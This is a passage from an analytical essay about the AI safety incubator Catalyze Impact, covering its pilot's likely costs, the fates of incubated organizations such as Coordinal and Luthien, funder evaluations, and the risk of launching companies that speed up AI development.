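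Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, had been talking to Mehta since December and was interested in automating the replication of research. Mehta sent it a one-year budget of $1 million, a quarter of it for computing. In April, Coefficient Giving declined, saying that Mehta did not have enough research experience. Kidd's critic had raised a similar concern about founders who start without a veteran beside them. Catalyze had paired beginners with each other, which was not enough to win a grant of this size.

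#### Mehta's lessons

Mehta concluded that small grants may do more harm than good, because they keep a founder trying without paying for enough work to succeed. Coordinal's $125,000 was within the range that Catalyze thought could launch a nonprofit, but the lower half of that range looks too low for a project that needs a lot of computing and two Bay Area salaries. Mehta wanted at least six to twelve months without thinking about fundraising. Part of the trouble was also how Coordinal used the money it had. Mehta admitted to having been too frugal, and thought the RE-Bench experiments should have come six to ten months earlier.

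Another lesson is that AI companies tend to build tools like Coordinal's anyway, and faster than a small outside group can. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, overtook an early version of Mehta's system, and newer models soon matched or beat the RE-Bench scores. Coaching on fundraising or management would not have fixed this. An incubator could have helped by asking at the start whether the big companies were about to build the same thing, although that was harder to see in late 2024 than it is now.

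Mehta also came to doubt the standard advice to find a co-founder, calling it partly a way for funders to reduce their risk. Mehta thought that both splits at Coordinal were right and should have come sooner, or that working alone from the start would have been better. That conflicts somewhat with another of the lessons, that running the organization, doing the research and building the cloud infrastructure were three jobs. Mehta wondered whether it would have been better to have no organization, only funding for independent work and a loose affiliation somewhere. Catalyze had originally planned to support independent researchers, before it turned to incubation.

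Mehta also made more ordinary mistakes, such as continually adding features, rarely showing anyone the work, and refusing on principle to give funders numerical estimates of how much the project would reduce the risk from AI. Mehta now thinks it would have been wiser to provide the estimates, though a reader replied that made-up numbers are arbitrary and that refusing was reasonable. The postmortem still describes Catalyze warmly, as a good place to work out what building an organization would involve. But Mehta was pessimistic about starting new organizations under current funding conditions. One founder's bad year doesn't settle whether that pessimism is justified, though Mehta tried harder than most to follow the advice to found an organization.

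### Luthien and the others

Luthien also changed from a charity to a company. By early 2026 it had a second founder, Scott Wofford, and had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup program that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, partly to meet Seldon Lab's requirement and partly because grants arrived more slowly than the market was changing. About a year after the pilot, it was still waiting for the IRS to make donations to it tax-deductible. Its new charter created a board seat for a director who would protect the company's mission, but the founders put off filling it.

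By that summer Dhyani was working on a new project, Separatrix, which studies how to make honest cooperation between people and AI systems worthwhile for both. *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, its funding appeal, refers to a Luthien postmortem and says that Separatrix was running on about $30,000 left over from Luthien. Dhyani's profile shows about $205,000 in donations to Separatrix. If the pilot helped Dhyani become able to start and fund safety projects, some of its value lasted beyond Luthien, but Catalyze's count of organizations does not include that value.

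Two of the three organizations that Catalyze singled out in 2025 had therefore stopped by the middle of 2026. The third, Wiser Human, had received by far the least seed money. Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest* form dates its founding to the Catalyze program in January 2025 and describes plans for further safeguards. Young organizations often fail, and the fate of several others in the cohort is unknown, so these three cannot establish its survival rate. Among these three, though, early fundraising was a poor guide to which would last.

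The AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed direction within months. It had planned a fellowship for 25 employees of leading AI companies, but Catalyze's 2025 report lists its co-founder Cecilia Callas as the founder of an AI safety communications organization with seed funding. TamperSec was still expanding when jonathan h advertised for two engineers and a business development lead, with a 16 March deadline, apparently in 2025. It had hoped to have a market-ready product that year.

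The change at Netholabs is the most worrying. Catalyze presented it as a research organization "dedicated to preserving and enhancing human agency". Netholabs now describes itself as building general intelligence, and expects its brain recordings to lead to more efficient AI and more capable robots. The wording may be aimed at investors, and the work with animals may have changed very little. But it reads like the description of a company trying to make AI more powerful, an outcome Catalyze had said it would try to avoid through its choice of founders.

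## Whether incubating founders is worth the cost and the risk

### What the pilot probably cost

Catalyze Impact has not published what the London pilot cost. The nearest guide is its 2023 proposal for a larger program, with a budget of $635,000 for 20 participants. More than half of that was for participants' living and travel expenses: $149,000 for accommodation, $146,000 for stipends, $24,000 for travel and $18,000 for lunches. Salaries for a team of four came to $139,000 over eight months, or a little over $50,000 a year each. Most of the rest was for office space and a 15% reserve.

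Catalyze said it would try to run a smaller version if it raised at least $260,000. With fewer participants, each would have fewer possible partners, which Catalyze thought could sharply reduce the number of successful organizations. It also expected a shorter program to leave little time to prepare for fundraising and to deter older people with families to support. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, half of that minimum, and decided to go ahead anyway.

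The pilot had at least sixteen participants and spent one month in London instead of two. At the 2023 prices, it would have cost roughly $280,000 without stipends, or $400,000 if every participant took the full stipend. It may have cost much less. Bos said in 2023 that $5,000 kept Catalyze running for a month, and if the team still spent that little during the pilot, the total without stipends would be about $160,000.

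The full $635,000 comes to about $58,000 for each of the eleven organizations, and the $130,000 comes to about $12,000 each. The estimate of $280,000 to $400,000 comes to $25,000 to $36,000 each.

These figures don't include the participants' time. Sixteen people working full-time for three months put in four years of work. At $100,000 a year, which is within the $75,000 to $150,000 that Catalyze Impact offered its own new hires in 2025, that is worth $400,000. Stipends pay for some of this time, so counting both would be double counting. Adding the time to the $280,000 gives $680,000, or about $62,000 per organization. In 2023 Catalyze saw a medium risk that the program would take up time that talented people could have used better elsewhere, and a medium risk that other projects would have made better use of the money.

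The largest cost may come after the program, when the new organizations raise money. Ten of the pilot's organizations wanted at least $4.5 million between them, and if they get it from donors who would otherwise have supported other AI safety work, that work loses the money. Catalyze hoped to avoid this in its own fundraising by finding money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety, but it is harder to ensure that the organizations it incubates do the same.

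### What an earlier start is worth

Participants thought the program had saved them 11 months on average. Suppose each organization saved 11 months and cost $62,000 to incubate, including the founders' time.

| What happens to the organization | Months of work added by Catalyze | Cost per added month |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts, and started 11 months sooner | 11 | $5,600 |
| It lasts, and started 5.5 months sooner | 5.5 | $11,300 |
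| It closes after 18 months, and would have started anyway | 0 | No months added |
| It closes after 18 months, and would never have started otherwise | 18 | $3,400 |

Halving the speed-up doubles the price. In the third case, the organization runs for 18 months and then closes, so it does the same amount of work whether it starts in 2025 or 2026. An earlier start may still be useful, because safety work could matter more before AI advances further, and the founders find out sooner that they should do something else. But the 11-month figure is worth a lot only for organizations that last.

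Even $11,300 is not much compared with what an organization costs to run. More Light, the pilot's charity for whistleblowers, wanted about $700,000 for its first year. Whether incubating an organization is worthwhile depends much more on how good its work is than on how much the incubation costs.

### Who would have founded anyway

TamperSec would very likely exist without Catalyze. It started two months before the program and also had support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and def/acc, a program for founders run by Entrepreneur First. In November 2025, Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* listed it among security startups backed by venture capital, which is a good sign for TamperSec but little evidence of Catalyze's impact.

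Coordinal is the opposite case. Its founder could not imagine it existing without Catalyze, and it closed in little more than a year. Two organizations are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because the founders most likely to succeed tend to have other offers. An incubator that picks the strongest applicants can therefore produce a list of successful organizations, most of which would have existed without it. If it instead picks founders who have no other options, it will make more of a difference, but more of them will fail. Catalyze has no comparison group, so it can't tell which kind of incubator it is.

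Timaeus, the most successful organization linked to Catalyze, did not come from the pilot. It studies how neural networks develop as they train. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts it as part of Catalyze's track record in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), while noting that "counterfactuals are always difficult". Timaeus already existed when Catalyze wrote its 2023 proposal, and its chief operating officer, Stan van Wingerden, sat on Catalyze's board.

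Others have a better claim to the credit. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people, including Kidd, gave Timaeus its first $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date. Manifund calculates that if its grants to Timaeus had been an investment, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on this kind of grantmaking in total.

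This is the best argument for backing unproven founders, since one Timaeus could make up for many organizations like Coordinal. But Manifund was raising money when it made the calculation, and it chose the example with hindsight. Manifund also treated a later grant like a rise in share price, although a big grant shows only that a funder is impressed, not that the research has made AI safer. The example also supports grants more than incubators, because a donor who can spot such founders could fund them directly. Catalyze may have helped Timaeus with advice or contacts, but the $143,000 that got Timaeus started is less than a quarter of what Catalyze wanted for one cohort.

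### What Catalyze adds in 2026

When Catalyze started, a would-be founder in AI safety had few places to go for help. By late 2025, Kidd listed half a dozen. Kidd says one of them, Halcyon Futures, helped launch Goodfire, Transluce and several others. Another was Seldon Lab, which Luthien later joined. Mowshowitz's list of charities includes Atlas Computing, which switched in 2025 from technical research to creating organizations the field lacks. Mowshowitz compares it to Charity Entrepreneurship, which Catalyze modeled itself on.

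Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, has moved toward founders who are further along. Its six-month residency, starting in January 2027, will take three to six teams that have already decided what to build. Constellation will give them desks, introductions to funders and a staff member to help with decisions. It won't provide a curriculum or money, and it won't take shares. It expects most of the teams to have funding already. Teams without funding can meet funders that make grants of at least $250,000, more than any of Catalyze's three highlighted organizations had raised by the time of its 2025 report.

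That leaves Catalyze with people who have no partner or no settled plan. Constellation thinks there is "already plenty of support for people exploring ideas", which, if true, is bad news for Catalyze. But the short San Francisco program filled up within a week in late 2026, which suggests that demand at this stage is still high. Signing up for two weeks is much easier, though, than giving up a job for three months.

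Founders can also go through several programs in turn, as both Luthien and Coordinal did. Catalyze might be a good first step toward Seldon or Constellation, but it would then share the credit for the results. A founder it turned away in 2026 would also have more alternatives than one turned away in 2024. Each place in its program therefore probably makes less difference than it used to.

First funding may also be getting easier to find. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund, which Catalyze was applying to in 2023, and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has full-time staff. The new fund plans to give money early and quickly and to tolerate failure, because it expects much more philanthropic money and wants the field to be able to use it. If it works as intended, founders will depend less on Catalyze's circle of donors. But if money becomes plentiful while good organizations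 remain rare, spending $62,000 to start one will look cheaper than it does now.

### What funders and reviewers made of it

Kidd supported Catalyze in 2023 largely because of experience running MATS. Many MATS researchers were interested in founding organizations, but most had no business experience and knew few suitable partners. Kidd also hoped that new organizations would pursue neglected research ideas and expand outside auditing of AI models. The grant covered three months of Catalyze's costs and was meant to keep it operating until it found a larger donor.

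Kidd's reservations on Catalyze Impact's Manifund page have held up well. One was that the field might not yet have enough senior research talent to lead many new organizations. Catalyze argued at the time that AI safety had more trained researchers than jobs. Both can be true, since someone who does good research under a mentor may be years away from being able to direct other people's research. Coefficient Giving later turned Coordinal down over this concern. Kidd also noted that nobody on the core team had much experience choosing which AI safety projects to fund, and advised Catalyze to recruit an adviser who did.

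Kidd disclosed several conflicts of interest. Kidd advised Catalyze, had co-founded LISA, where Catalyze wanted to hold the program, and sat on LISA's board. Kozaronek had been through MATS, and many of the participants would have been too. MATS's funders might count those participants' achievements in its favor. Kidd had no direct financial stake, but the endorsement still came from an insider, and the next commenter to praise the project on the page also knew Kozaronek personally.

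After the pilot, a funder with a more formal process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluated Catalyze. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $74,000 for Catalyze from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, including $40,000 awarded before the round ended. This was a small part of the $34 million round, and slightly less than a year's pay for one of the two people Catalyze wanted to hire that autumn.

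Catalyze's money came entirely from the three evaluators on the fund's Freedom Track. The six on the Main Track recommended nothing for Catalyze but $53,000 for Seldon, another incubator, which got nothing from the Freedom Track. Live Theory, one of the pilot's eleven organizations, got more than Catalyze, with $128,000, although up to $70,000 of that depended on other donors giving too.

Mowshowitz was one of the three Freedom Track evaluators, so his entry on Catalyze in *The Big Nonprofits Post* is not an independent second opinion. It puts Catalyze in the lowest of three confidence levels, though he calls even this "high praise", since most charities would not make the list at all. He found the application solid and liked the idea of an incubator more than another training program, but he wasn't convinced the field needed more of either and saw no particular reason why this was the team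 to do it.

Mowshowitz's broader views are more favorable to Catalyze than his entry on it is. He is skeptical of programs that bring more people into AI safety, because so many good organizations already need money, but he makes an exception for leaders and managers, who are scarce almost everywhere. He writes that a program that reliably produced them would be "a very interesting funding opportunity". Catalyze could argue that it is such a program, but it would need to show that its founders learn to lead organizations, and most founders in the pilot did not yet have anyone to lead.

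### Making it easier to found what?

Joe's comment on the 2023 announcement is still the most careful criticism of incubating AI safety organizations. Joe doubted that a program to create organizations would necessarily do good, and expected that making them easier to found would favor ideas that weren't neglected. Joe suggested that incubators give the most help to the organizations that are hardest to start, for instance by spending a lot of time with people whose ideas are promising but hard to explain to a funder.

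Catalyze planned to judge proposals by whether they had a clear path to impact, whether they could grow, and how promising a panel of experts found them. The criteria did not include whether anyone else was already working on the problem, and requiring a clear path favors ideas that are easy to explain. The panel was supposed to include people with differing opinions, which might have helped an odd idea win at least one supporter. The pilot did accept some unusual projects. One was Live Theory's plan for research methods that adapt to context, which is about as hard to explain as anything in the field, and the project received funding.

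Joe also argued that a great organization that takes a long time to create is worth far more than a mediocre one created quickly, and that often the same people could have founded either. Joe thought the expectation that founders should have a concrete plan within a few months was among the most harmful in the field. Catalyze's program had founders pitching to donors after about three months, and the statistic it emphasizes most is how much time it saved them. If Joe is right, a founder who would have used those 11 months to think of a better idea lost something by joining. The survey could not detect this loss, because participants don't know what ideas they would have had.

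Joe also urged Catalyze to collect as much data as it could about how new organizations go wrong, and to ask funders for extra money to do it. Catalyze Impact did not respond to any of Joe's suggestions in detail, though its later search for neglected gaps partly addresses them. Its 2025 advertisement for a program lead listed tracking funding, the organizations' impact, and participants' satisfaction among the duties. Assigning this work was sensible, but it would have been more useful before the first cohort.

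### The risk of founding another AI company

A reader of the same announcement claimed that all the leading AI companies had begun as attempts to found AI safety organizations. Another reader said this was untrue, because Anthropic had set out from the start to build large models and DeepMind didn't look like an attempted safety organization. But the second reader agreed that safety had motivated these companies, and said the people involved knew they would also be building the most advanced AI.

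The correction makes the problem harder for Catalyze, whose first safeguard is to choose founders who care about safety. By the second reader's account, the founders of the leading AI companies cared about safety too. Selecting for good intentions keeps out people who don't mind the risk, but not those who believe the safest course is to build powerful AI themselves.

The other defenses, a restrictive charter and carefully vetted investors and board members, are more promising because they don't depend on founders keeping the same views. But founders have to accept them at the start, when they badly need money and can't be choosy about who provides it. Even then the defenses can go unused, like the board seat that Luthien left empty. A third reader suggested that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so that nobody would have a reason to make it worth more.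 The suggestion may have been a joke, but it is the only one in the discussion that would change the founders' incentives after they had left the program.

Some of the pilot's projects carried this risk in the work itself. A system that automates safety research can automate other AI research with few changes. Thibodeau's company, listed as [Stealth], acknowledged the danger when Catalyze Impact presented the cohort, and planned to share part of its technology only with vetted researchers. It also cited protecting its competitive advantage, so safety and business interests both favored restricting access. Those interests may not always align, as the change in how Netholabs describes itself suggests. Kidd had recommended in 2023 that Catalyze find an adviser experienced in judging research that could be used for good or ill.

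Catalyze rated the chance of accidentally speeding up AI as low, which seems right for any one organization. A two-person startup with $100,000 is unlikely to make much difference to companies that spend billions. But Catalyze sorted its risks only by likelihood, and this one matters because of how bad it could be. If one incubated company became a serious competitor in the race to build more powerful AI, it could do more harm than the other ten did good. This becomes more likely as the companies succeed, since those that attract the most investment have the means to join the race.
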